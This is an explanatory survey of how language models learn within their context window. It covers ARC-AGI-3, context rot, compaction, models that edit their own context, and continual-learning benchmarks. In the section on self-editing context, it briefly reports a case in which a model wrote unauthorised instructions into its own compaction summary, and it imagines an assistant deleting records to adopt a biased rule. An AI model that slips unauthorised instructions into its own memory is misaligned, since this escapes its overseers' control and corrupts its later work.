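Models in CL-bench were weakest when they had to work out the rules from data, solving 11.8% of such tasks on average. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests only this skill. It consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

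The designers allowed only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects chase others. They left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked that each game differed from existing ones, partly by asking whether one short program could solve two of them.

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of moves among only those who finished it. People could solve every game. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many moves it needs compared with people, and *Schema* (2026) notes that extra moves lower the score steeply. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

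Six months later, models had nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% on unpublished games. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

Part of the jump came from the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compacted long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8% from the standard setup. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%,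 which is still a large advance.

Both setups use the same fixed weights, so the gap between them measures how much a model loses when it has only its own notes. Astra took good notes, inventing a kind of shorthand algebra to record where objects were, how they moved and what it planned to do next. An accounts assistant that relies on a memory file after its session ends is in a similar position, but its notes have to last for months.

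GPT-6 Astra had never seen the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet it ended up playing them better than the typical person who finished them, without a weight update during play. This contradicts the broad claim that context teaches facts but not skills. The claim might still hold for new skills, because ARC-AGI-3 is built from familiar parts and its difficulty is meant to come from combining simple ideas.

For some models, reading the grids was a bigger obstacle than learning the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The text versions are not exact copies, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the results suggest that models could already explore and infer rules when the leading scores on the original games were low.

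### Where the ability to learn came from

Learning during a game takes place in the context window, but the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% came largely with new models, and therefore new weights. ARC Prize's November list shows how much the weights matter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company and season, scored 2.8%.

Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something similar happened with its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which ask for the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which leaves it less to learn from the real ones. The paper appeared before GPT-6 Astra and offers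 no evidence about that model. Such training is also harder when the hidden games differ from the public ones.

In the 2024 contest, the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 was test-time training, which briefly updates a model's weights by training it on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. It reached 53.5%. The 2025 winners on ARC-AGI-2 used it again, on a model with 4 billion weights, and reached 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% and 95.8% on the two tests. This is not a fair comparison, because the contest entries had far less computing power, but it fits the Kalamang result for Llama. Updating the weights for each new task helps a small model a good deal, while a much stronger model may be able to work out the answer by reasoning in its context.

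Neither approach has been tested on a skill that takes long to build. A new clerk, for example, spends months learning which customers exaggerate. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 intended each game to take a person about 20 minutes at most, and each has fixed rules and a definite end. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, recommends that future tests contradict players' familiar assumptions and make learning accumulate. A game in which objects vanish when nobody looks at them would contradict one such assumption.

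## How performance changes as the context grows

A 20-minute game fits easily in a context window, but a clerk's first months take up far more room. Even when a sentence is in the window, a model can answer as if it were not there. Claude 2.1, a 2023 Anthropic model with a 200,000-token window, often failed to answer questions that depended on a single sentence deep inside a long document. The programmer Simon Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, describes how Anthropic raised the model's score from 27% to 98% by ending the prompt with the opening words of an answer, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The model could already find the sentence, but without those words it usually didn't.

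The name "context rot" comes from a June 2025 comment on the forum Hacker News. The commenter wrote that output quality drops fast in long working sessions as distractions and dead ends pile up in the context. With Gemini 2.5, the commenter put the start of the decline at around 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the window. In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming tool Aider, had put the threshold for coding at 25,000 to 30,000 tokens.

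### Chroma's tests of 18 models

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper, reported that models used a passage best when it was at the start or end of the prompt and worst when it was in the middle. The usual test at the time was to hide one sentence in a long text and ask about it, which a model can often pass by matching words. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, which is in Helsinki. Scores dropped considerably as the text grew. But 72.4% of the questions need outside knowledge like the museum's location, so NoLiMa tests a model's knowledge as well as its ability to find information in a long text.

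Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and tried to vary only the length of the text. In one experiment, the question was what writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The answer had eight versions, some worded much more like the question than others, and each was hidden in essays or scientific papers of various lengths. When the texts were short, the better models could answer correctly with all eight versions. As the texts grew, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for answers worded less like the question. The position of the answer in the text made no notable difference, contrary to what *Lost in the Middle* would suggest.

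They then added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong, such as one about advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the context got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. An accounts department's files contain many distractors, such as last year's credit limit for the same customer. A confident wrong answer would do more harm there than a reply that the answer could not be found, because nobody would know to check it.

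The most practical experiment used 306 questions about a user's past conversations. One version of the prompt contained the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, and the other contained only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short prompt. Letting the models reason first helped with both versions, but they still did better with the short one.

Chroma sells retrieval software, which replaces a long prompt with a short one, so it had a commercial reason to look for this result. But it published its code, and the tests are simple to repeat. A fairer criticism is that the comparison favors retrieval, because the short prompts were based on human labels of what was relevant. A real search would miss some of the relevant text, as the embedding models did in Weller and colleagues' tests.

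In one experiment, the models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it (for example, one "apples" among the repetitions of "apple"). All of them got worse as the text grew. Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the text at around 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. This experiment is weaker evidence about how well models read long texts than it looks, because the output grows with the input and the researchers had turned reasoning off or down to its minimum.

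Chroma did not explain the mechanism behind any of these results. It is especially hard to explain why all 18 models found the hidden sentence more easily when the researchers had shuffled the surrounding sentences than when the essays made sense.

### How much of the problem is left

By 2026 developers were using harder tests. The most common is an eight-needle test published by OpenAI. The model reads a long artificial conversation with many similar requests and replies, including eight replies of the same kind, and has to reproduce a particular one of those eight. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Matching words doesn't help, because all the tapir poems match equally well.

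In March 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on this test with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of context and 86.0% with 64,000 to 128,000, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores. Its score dropped steeply at longer contexts. The table compares its scores at the longest lengths with those in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement.

| Tokens in the context | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
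|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 57.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

All six figures come from OpenAI. Scores from different companies are much harder to compare. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three scores for the same model, GPT-5.2, at about 256,000 tokens (77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9%). They differ because the testers allowed different amounts of reasoning and averaged the results differently. Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%. The coding service CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off for honesty. There seem to be no published eight-needle scores for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

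Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. That challenge is finding an item, which is the simplest use of a context. In the GraphWalks test, the model instead receives a long list of links between nodes and has to trace which nodes it can reach from a given start. Agentpedia, quoting the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Context rot may not explain all of these drops because, as Chroma points out, a longer list also describes a bigger network, which is harder to search regardless of context length.

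Noticing what is missing from a text is a separate difficulty. In AbsenceBench, the model gets a text and a copy with some lines removed, and must identify the missing lines. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average score, 71.2%, but it scored only 30.9% on changes to computer code. The texts were fairly short (10 to 200 changed lines of code, or 100 to 1,000 lines of poetry), so length can't have been the main problem. An accounts assistant needs this ability to notice when a file lacks a delivery record it should contain. The scores are more than a year old, and current models may do much better.

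AI labs now also test long context by giving models long tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists one long-context test, ProgramBench, which Anthropic also uses to test teams of agents. Anthropic says the earlier Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks, though this is the company's description of its own product. Millions of tokens would fill several context windows, so the model must have been relying on notes or summaries.

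The strongest models of late 2026 have mostly overcome the trouble that 2025 models had finding one item in a long text. GPT-6 Astra makes no errors on the eight-needle test up to about half a million tokens, and few up to a million. These models are still less reliable at combining many items spread over a million tokens than over 250,000, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Older or cheaper models may still have the 2025 problem, and scores on artificial conversations poorly predict how well a model will handle a year of real invoices and emails. Being able to find things in a long history also doesn't mean that the history helps a model with later tasks, and measuring that takes separate benchmarks.

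### Distraction, training length and attention

Researchers have three main explanations for context rot, and all of them could be partly right.

One explanation for the decline is distraction, meaning that a longer text contains more things that look like the answer and the model picks the wrong one. Chroma's results with planted distractors support this, as do the dead ends in programming sessions, where an agent's failed attempts look very much like its successful one. But Chroma's scores also fell with length when the researchers planted no distractors, even when they hid the target sentence in texts on an unrelated subject, so look-alikes are probably not the whole cause.

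The attention account blames the way attention divides its shares, which Yu and colleagues used to prove that a question counts for less as a prompt grows. Suppose a model gives the one relevant token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Its share of the attention is then

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 10,000) = 9.1% among 10,000 ordinary tokens
1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1,000,000) = 0.1% among a million

To get back to 9.1% among a million tokens, the relevant token needs 100,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Weights rise exponentially with attention scores, so this hundredfold increase takes only about 4.6 more points of score (the natural logarithm of 100). Training that included texts of that length could teach a model to separate the scores that far. Look-alikes are harder to separate, because raising the score of the second tapir poem tends to raise the score of the third as well. AbsenceBench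 suggests a limit that more training might not remove so easily. Attention can only go to something in the text, so a model has nothing to attend to where a line was deleted.

The third explanation, which Amodei gave Patel, is that performance drops because models are served at longer contexts than they were trained on. He said that developers "just have to train at longer contexts" and then find the memory to serve them. Chroma's study includes an open example of this mismatch, in which the researchers used a technique called YaRN to stretch the Qwen models from 32,768 tokens to 131,072. Patel wondered whether the same computing power would cover fewer training texts if they were longer, which would give developers a reason to train mostly on short ones.

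The rise from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months fits Amodei's view fairly well. It shows that there was no fixed barrier at a million tokens, at least for this kind of test. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what it had changed, and teaching the model to ignore look-alikes would produce the same rise. The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are harder for Amodei's view to explain. Both models fell from 97% or 98% on the shortest contexts to below 80% at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, which is within the window OpenAI sold with each. His view explains this only if OpenAI trained both mostly on much shorter texts. That may well be so, but developers rarely publish the lengths they train on. A lack of long training texts can't explain why the Gemini models had trouble copying 500 words, though the strangeness of the task might.

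A fairly simple experiment would help separate the three explanations. A developer could train several copies of one model that differ only in the length of their training texts, then test each copy at every length, with and without look-alikes. If Amodei is right, each copy's score should hold steady up to about the length of its longest training text, then drop. If attention sets the limit, scores should fall even at lengths that the training covered. If distraction is the main cause, adding look-alikes to a text of fixed length should lower scores about as much as lengthening the text. Small open models would be cheap enough for this, although their results might not carry over to the largest models.

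### Compaction and sub-agents

Most working systems keep the context short to limit the decline in performance and to save memory and money. The most common method is compaction. In a typical setup, once the context is 80% full, the model summarises everything except the original instructions and the ten most recent events, then continues from the summary.

Compaction loses information because it requires deciding what matters before knowing what the rest of the job will need. OpenAI concedes that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for such losses with four deliberately easy tasks. In one, the model updates a Sudoku board as the user sends moves. In another, it must remember certain items word for word. GPT-5.4 was limited to 32,000 tokens of context and given up to 24 times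 as much input. Summaries lost some of the material and invented some, and none of the existing methods tested was perfect on all four tasks.

OpenAI's newer arrangement in Codex, its programming assistant, lets GPT-6 Astra keep running notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. This discards nothing, but it works only if the model detects that its notes may be missing something.

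Another way is to use sub-agents. The main model hands part of the job to a second copy, which starts with an empty context, does the reading and returns only its conclusion. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, according to the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. A team also does more searching in total, so fresh contexts may not explain the whole gain. Shao and colleagues found no such benefit when the task was improving a single codebase over 12 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.4 with up to five sub-agents and 51.0 without them.

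Sub-agents suit work that splits into separate pieces, but no single context holds everything. If one sub-agent reads the order for an invoice and another reads the delivery record, neither context shows that the quantities disagree. The main model can detect the mismatch only if both sub-agents report the quantity.

### Models that edit their own context

An ordinary model can only add to its context. If cₜ is the context at step t and f is the model, then the next context is the old one with the model's output joined to the end:

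cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ f(cₜ)

Shao and colleagues drop this restriction, so that cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ) and the model can produce any new context. They copy the context into a file and tell the model where the file is. The model edits the file with ordinary text commands, and the changes take effect at the next step. They call a model that works this way a context language model. In one run, the model replaced its history with a scoreboard of its sub-agents, updated the scoreboard 163 times and kept its whole context at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

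The method worked with existing models and no extra training. On the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, limited to a 32,000-token window, answered 59.4% of the questions, against about 53% with automatic summaries, and needed 21.5% less computation. On the 12-hour programming jobs, Qwen scored 44.6 against 42.3 with about two-fifths of the computation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.0 against 42.3. Most of these tests used a window about a thirtieth the size of the million-token windows now available. They show how to work within a small window, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the method is worth using with a million tokens.

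Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in the NVIDIA report *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, studied that question by varying the context limit from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In their more conservative system, the model can replace any part of its history with a summary, and the software archives the original so the model can retrieve it. On 90 questions about US government finances, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% with this system at a limit of 32,000 tokens, compared with 21% with automatic compaction. The advantage shrank as the limit rose. On 22 machine learning competitions, which need less context, the advantage was small and appeared only at the tightest limits.

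Other models used the same tools less well. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks and did worse than with automatic compaction until the limit was large. When a warning told it that space was running out, it usually just gave its answer. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted too readily. Every model had instructions to consider compacting only once its context was 85% full. Without that line, Kimi first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token limit, and both models scored about 8 points below automatic compaction at that limit and above. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, went back to the archive for removed text after 19% of its compactions.

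Devoto and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training explains GPT's lead, but they don't know how any of the four companies trained its model. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of training on a small model with 9 billion weights. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus when it edited its own context and 34.7% with automatic summaries. Afterward the scores were nearly equal, at 42.5% and 42.1%, and self-editing used about 40% less computation. A small model apparently needs weight updates before editing its own context is worthwhile. Larger models can learn some of this skill from text, since a written guide that another model had refined by trial and error raised accuracy on one of the four easy tasks by up to 35.9 points.

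A model that rewrites its context can also add things nobody told it. Shao and colleagues cite a case reported by OpenAI in which a model put unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summary, which then affected its later work. Similarly, after deleting records of disputes in which Pellam Freight was wrong, an accounts assistant could adopt a rule that the company's complaints are always justified.

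## Benchmarks that test whether learning builds up over a series of tasks

Ordinary benchmarks start the model afresh on every question, so they can't show whether the accounts assistant is better at its job in December than it was in January. In an August 2026 talk, Asawa, who leads Continual Learning Bench, compared this to watching someone do a series of tasks and pretending that the person forgets each one before starting the next.

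Stringing together questions from an existing benchmark doesn't make a good test of whether learning builds up. Asawa's example was AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems share no structure, so solving the first probably won't make anyone much better at the second. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using agents with text-based memories on coding, research and reasoning tasks. One kind of series guaranteed that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and the other didn't. In the series without that guarantee, the memory designs differed little in their results, and memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

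The accounts department falls somewhere between the two. Notes on Pellam Freight's last four disputes should help with the fifth, but they may be useless or misleading for a new customer's dispute.

### Six series with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench has 301 problems in six series. Each series contains hidden information that a model can't know from its training but can work out as it works through the problems.

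| Series | Problems | What a learner can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a product database | 40 | How the database names and stores things |
| Bug fixes in two Python projects | 19 | Where the important code is and how to test it |
| Scans of radio signals | 90 | Which channels are in use, including those silent at the moment |
| Poker hands | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits, such as never folding |
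| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | How fast each kind of product sells in each city |
| Studies of an invented disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival across all the studies |

Two or three specialists checked each series for realism and for whether a system with a memory ought to do better than one without.

In the database series, the system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. A system that remembers which table holds the electronics reviews can therefore score higher than one that has to look for it again.

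After question 20 the researchers migrate the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but keep the old one, so a query written from old notes still runs but returns an outdated price. They also split the dates of the musical instrument reviews into year and month columns, and blank out 30% of the original dates. According to Asawa, the system learns that a migration has happened and finds out when its answers are wrong. It has to work out which of its old knowledge still holds.

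### How gain works

To measure gain, Asawa and colleagues run every system through each series twice, first with its memory on and then with a reset after every problem, so that nothing carries over. The gain on a problem is the reward with memory minus the reward with resets.

Question 8 asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. A system that has learned the table and column names needs one query and earns 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. A system that has to rediscover them might need three queries and earn 1 − 3/15 = 0.80, which is 0.13 less.

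Rewards in the six series have different scales, so the researchers divide the gain by the most the system could have gained. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.05 points out of 40 on the database series with its memory, and 8.20 after resets. Its normalised gain is

(22.05 − 8.20) ÷ (40 − 8.20) = 43.6%

The overall score averages this figure over the six series. Nobody could reach 100%, because that would require answering the first question about an unknown database correctly without running any queries, so it is hard to tell whether 25% is poor or fairly good. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, is still working on human scores for some of the series.

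A system can also have a high gain because it starts badly. In the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of all twelve systems and the lowest reward. Its predictions were worse than reporting each study's average survival, but they were even worse without the notes. Asawa acknowledges this weakness of gain and recommends judging systems by gain, reward and cost together.

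### Full history against notes and playbooks

The simplest system keeps the full history. Every earlier question, query, answer and reward stays in the context window, and the model rereads all of it at each step. The other systems carry less forward:

- With the notepad, the model rewrites a set of notes at every turn, and the software puts the notes at the start of the next step. The model decides what to keep.
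- Mem0 is a memory product that extracts short statements from each step automatically. Before a new step, it searches them and supplies the ten that seem most relevant.
- ACE (short for "agentic context engineering") keeps a playbook, a list of lessons that it updates after each problem. It edits the list one entry at a time, so that repeated rewriting doesn't wear the lessons down to a few generalities.
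- Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation for the whole series and compact it as it grows.

The table compares the gains in the paper with those on the public leaderboard in late November 2026. The two sets of gains differ somewhat. The cost is for one run through all six series.

| System | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
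| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Full history with Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on gain in the paper and first on reward in both places. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than the dedicated memory systems. The difference is clearest for ACE, which cost over three times as much as full history with the same model and had less than half the gain in the paper.

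The conclusion is doubtful for Mem0. On the leaderboard it gained 3.5 percentage points more than full history with the same model, but in the paper the two were level, with margins of error of 6 and 9 points. Full history earned the higher reward, so part of Mem0's larger gain comes from a lower starting point. That starting point is uncertain because the researchers ran the version with resets only once per series, compared with five runs with memory.

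Results also varied a lot between the six series, which the overall ranking doesn't show. Full history earned the top reward in only two, the radio scans and the disease studies. Claude Code did best on the database questions and the poker, ACE on the bug fixes, and the notepad with Sonnet, narrowly, on the sales forecasts. Poker greatly lowered the notepad's overall score. Sonnet won 317 big blinds (a unit of stake) over the 120 hands without any memory, but only 115 with its own notes.

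The full-history method may do less well over a longer series of problems. The longest series has 120, and Asawa asks whether the method would get worse over hundreds or thousands.

### Old beliefs and new evidence

Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early mistaken conclusions even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Memory modules made this worse by storing false generalisations and outdated facts. Asawa's intuition, which he distinguished from a finding, is that a model treats what it has already written in a memory file as reliable, so it revises a settled note less readily than raw experience. This is plausible because a note seldom includes the evidence behind it, whereas the full history lets the model recheck that evidence.

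The system also made the opposite mistake in one sales series, letting the latest result outweigh everything it had previously seen of New York's sales. It decided it had forecast too many king-size beds for the city, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After a slightly lower score, it decided it had forecast too few and predicted 321, rising to 580 within four years.

In its fifteenth disease study, one system had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of them defined by traits that this study hadn't measured. Earlier studies had measured such traits, and the system had access to that information. But it dismissed the definitions as belonging to some other study and gave all 28 groups the same figures.

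To tell these failures apart, the researchers split each gain into two parts. The first comes from the opening problem of each new stage, such as question 21 in the database series, where only old knowledge can help. The second comes from the rest of the stage, where the system can learn from new feedback. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost none of the first kind of gain, which suggests that they mostly adapted to the current stage. But the first part is measured on very few problems, and in the database series it depends only on question 21, since there are no earlier questions to learn from at question 1.

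Because none of the systems changes its weights, the benchmark measures how much models learn from text but can't show whether weight updates would do better. Asawa said that few weight-updating systems were ready for realistic tasks and that his group was short of chips. He expects text-based methods to keep improving for a year or two and weight updates to work better in the long run. He would prefer that developers train models to be good learners from the start instead of adding the ability afterwards. His prediction is reasonable, but his results don't test it.

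### What newer models do with their notes

The newest models on the leaderboard are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The closest thing to a later result is a test by an Anthropic engineer, reported when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. besthub.dev's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough* identifies the test as the database series from Continual Learning Bench. Each question ran in a separate session, so the model could learn from earlier questions only through notes.

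According to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its failures and guesses but rarely consulted them. Opus 4.7 built a reference document and marked uncertain entries, but it verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 investigated a failure, checked the explanation, turned it into a rule and consulted the rule on later questions. It verified up to 73% of its answers.

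Neither account gives a gain, and the description of Fable 5 covers its best runs, so the result can't be compared directly with the others. It does suggest that the notepad did poorly partly because of the models writing the notes. Anthropic also reported that a file-based memory improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, but it did not publish the scores behind the ratio. Epoch AI used to chart the learning gains of new models on its own benchmark, but it has kept that analysis internal since September 2026.

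Continual-ARC, a newer benchmark, gives less favorable results for agents that decide for themselves what to remember. It presents a stream of small grid puzzles, each of which returns later with a new input, so the agent can reuse the rule but not the answer. Every demonstration or wrong answer uses one point from a budget of 16, and failing to solve the puzzle uses all 16. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that when three agent systems ran the stream with the model GPT-6 Luna and their usual memories, the memories reduced the points used by only 1.7 at most.

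One system loaded its skill files on almost every return visit, but the files contained only general advice. Another had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memories to load before it saw the puzzle, so it loaded the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have (Lorica, 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*). When the researchers told the agents to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, the memories saved between 17% and 62% of the cost that learning could have saved, so the agents could evidently produce useful memories but had not chosen to keep them on their own.

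### Eight kinds of update on one small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* does include weight updates. The researchers took a single model, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights and its reasoning mode off, and led it through a series of stages. Between stages they updated the system in one of eight ways:

- Two methods change only text: GEPA, which rewrites the prompt by trial and error, and the ACE playbook.
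- Two use supervised training. Plain fine-tuning trains on the correct answers, while SDFT also pulls the model towards the answers its own previous version would have given.
- Two use reinforcement learning. One is GRPO, and the other is SDPO, which trains the model to prefer its own higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones.
- Two adapt the model without a full weight update. Cartridges train a KV cache to stand in for a long text, and in-place test-time training changes some of the weights for each input and then resets them.

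After each stage, the researchers test the system on every stage, past and future, and arrange the scores in a forgetting matrix. The matrix below uses invented scores for an assistant that learns invoices first, then payroll, then tax.

| | Invoices | Payroll | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| After learning invoices | 70 | 35 | 40 |
| After learning payroll | 60 | 65 | 45 |
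| After learning tax | 55 | 50 | 70 |

Backward transfer is the average change in each earlier task between the moment the system learned it and the end of the series. Here invoices fell from 70 to 55 and payroll from 65 to 50:

backward transfer = [(55 − 70) + (50 − 65)] ÷ 2 = −15

A negative number means forgetting. Forward transfer is how much better the system is at a task just before learning it than it was at the very start:

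forward transfer = [(35 − 30) + (45 − 40)] ÷ 2 = +5

Learning invoices helped a little with payroll, and learning both helped a little with tax. Gain combines these effects in one number, so unlike the matrix, it can't always distinguish a system that learns and forgets quickly from one that learns slowly and keeps what it learns.

### When the subject changes

In the first series, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA improved its finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE's finance score rose and fell in the same way, but less sharply. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks.

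This looks like a strong result for weights, but it depends on a rule that a firm would have no reason to adopt. GEPA had to carry one prompt from stage to stage and rewrite it for each new subject. The three subjects also require different answer formats, such as a boxed number in finance and a tagged letter in biology, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. A biology prompt can therefore ruin the finance score even if the model knows as much finance as before. A firm would keep three prompts and load the one it needs, and the finance prompt would then work exactly as well after the biology stage. (It could also keep a separate adapter for each subject, so a fair test would allow both or neither.)

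*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested separate storage on 12 rounds of code repair. An agent that saved its lessons by type of task, and loaded only those for the current type, averaged 0.816, while an agent with the same lessons in one shared memory averaged 0.713. In a larger test with randomised task orders, the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates, and the separate memories did better than both. Separate memories require knowing which type a new task belongs to, which is easy for code repair and for most invoices. They also prevent the model from applying lessons from one subject to another.

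In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) found that automatic methods for improving an agent built on their earlier gains only if they checked that each change hadn't made the agent worse at something else.

Keeping all the material in one prompt avoids overwriting, but the tasks can still affect each other. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, gave language models several artificial tasks in turn within one prompt. Each task was a sequence in which each symbol depended on the previous one with fixed probabilities. Some models remembered a task better when its examples were spread out among the others, and an intermediate spacing worked best, much as it does when people study. The arrangement of old disputes in the assistant's context may therefore matter as well as their number, though the best spacing for these artificial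 tasks can't be assumed to carry over to invoices. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) confirms that tasks in one prompt can either help or interfere with each other, even though the weights stay the same.

### When the facts change

The second series used four copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. At each stage the model had to learn 500 facts that had changed since the previous copy, and the researchers tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 at the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers called this "catastrophic memorizing", a failure to update some beliefs without changing the others.

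Much of the effect came from the test, because many of the Wikipedia changes were only reformatting or reordered lists, with no new fact to learn. The researchers repeated the experiment with only real changes and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. This time, SDFT didn't damage the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones either. Most methods scored about the same as the untrained model. GRPO and SDPO did best at the last stage, scoring about 0.22 against 0.17 for the untrained model, which is a small difference on a test of this size.

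All these scores are low for facts that a system could look up. None of the eight methods searches the new copy of Wikipedia the way Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system would. The experiment shows that a small model is slow to absorb changed facts into its prompt or its weights, but a firm with a new price list would probably use search instead.

### Annual reports and the stock market

In the third series, the model read American companies' annual filings and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It learned from about 500 filings a year, in order from 2015 to 2020. The researchers wanted a task in which any useful pattern is weak, so that a system has to learn it over several years without being misled by one year's market. The untrained model was right about half the time.

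GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting later years. GEPA's prompt filled up with general advice on reading financial reports, none of it specific to how markets react. SDFT's accuracy on years it hadn't seen rose to about 62%, and Cartridges' accuracy stayed between 55% and 58%.

The 62% could be luck. By the end of the series, the only unseen year was 2020, which had 50 test filings, so the model got about 31 right. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 31 right about 6% of the time, so one such result among eight methods would not be surprising. SDFT also stayed at about 50% on past years. If it had learned a lasting pattern, its accuracy should have improved there too.

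### Chains of web tasks

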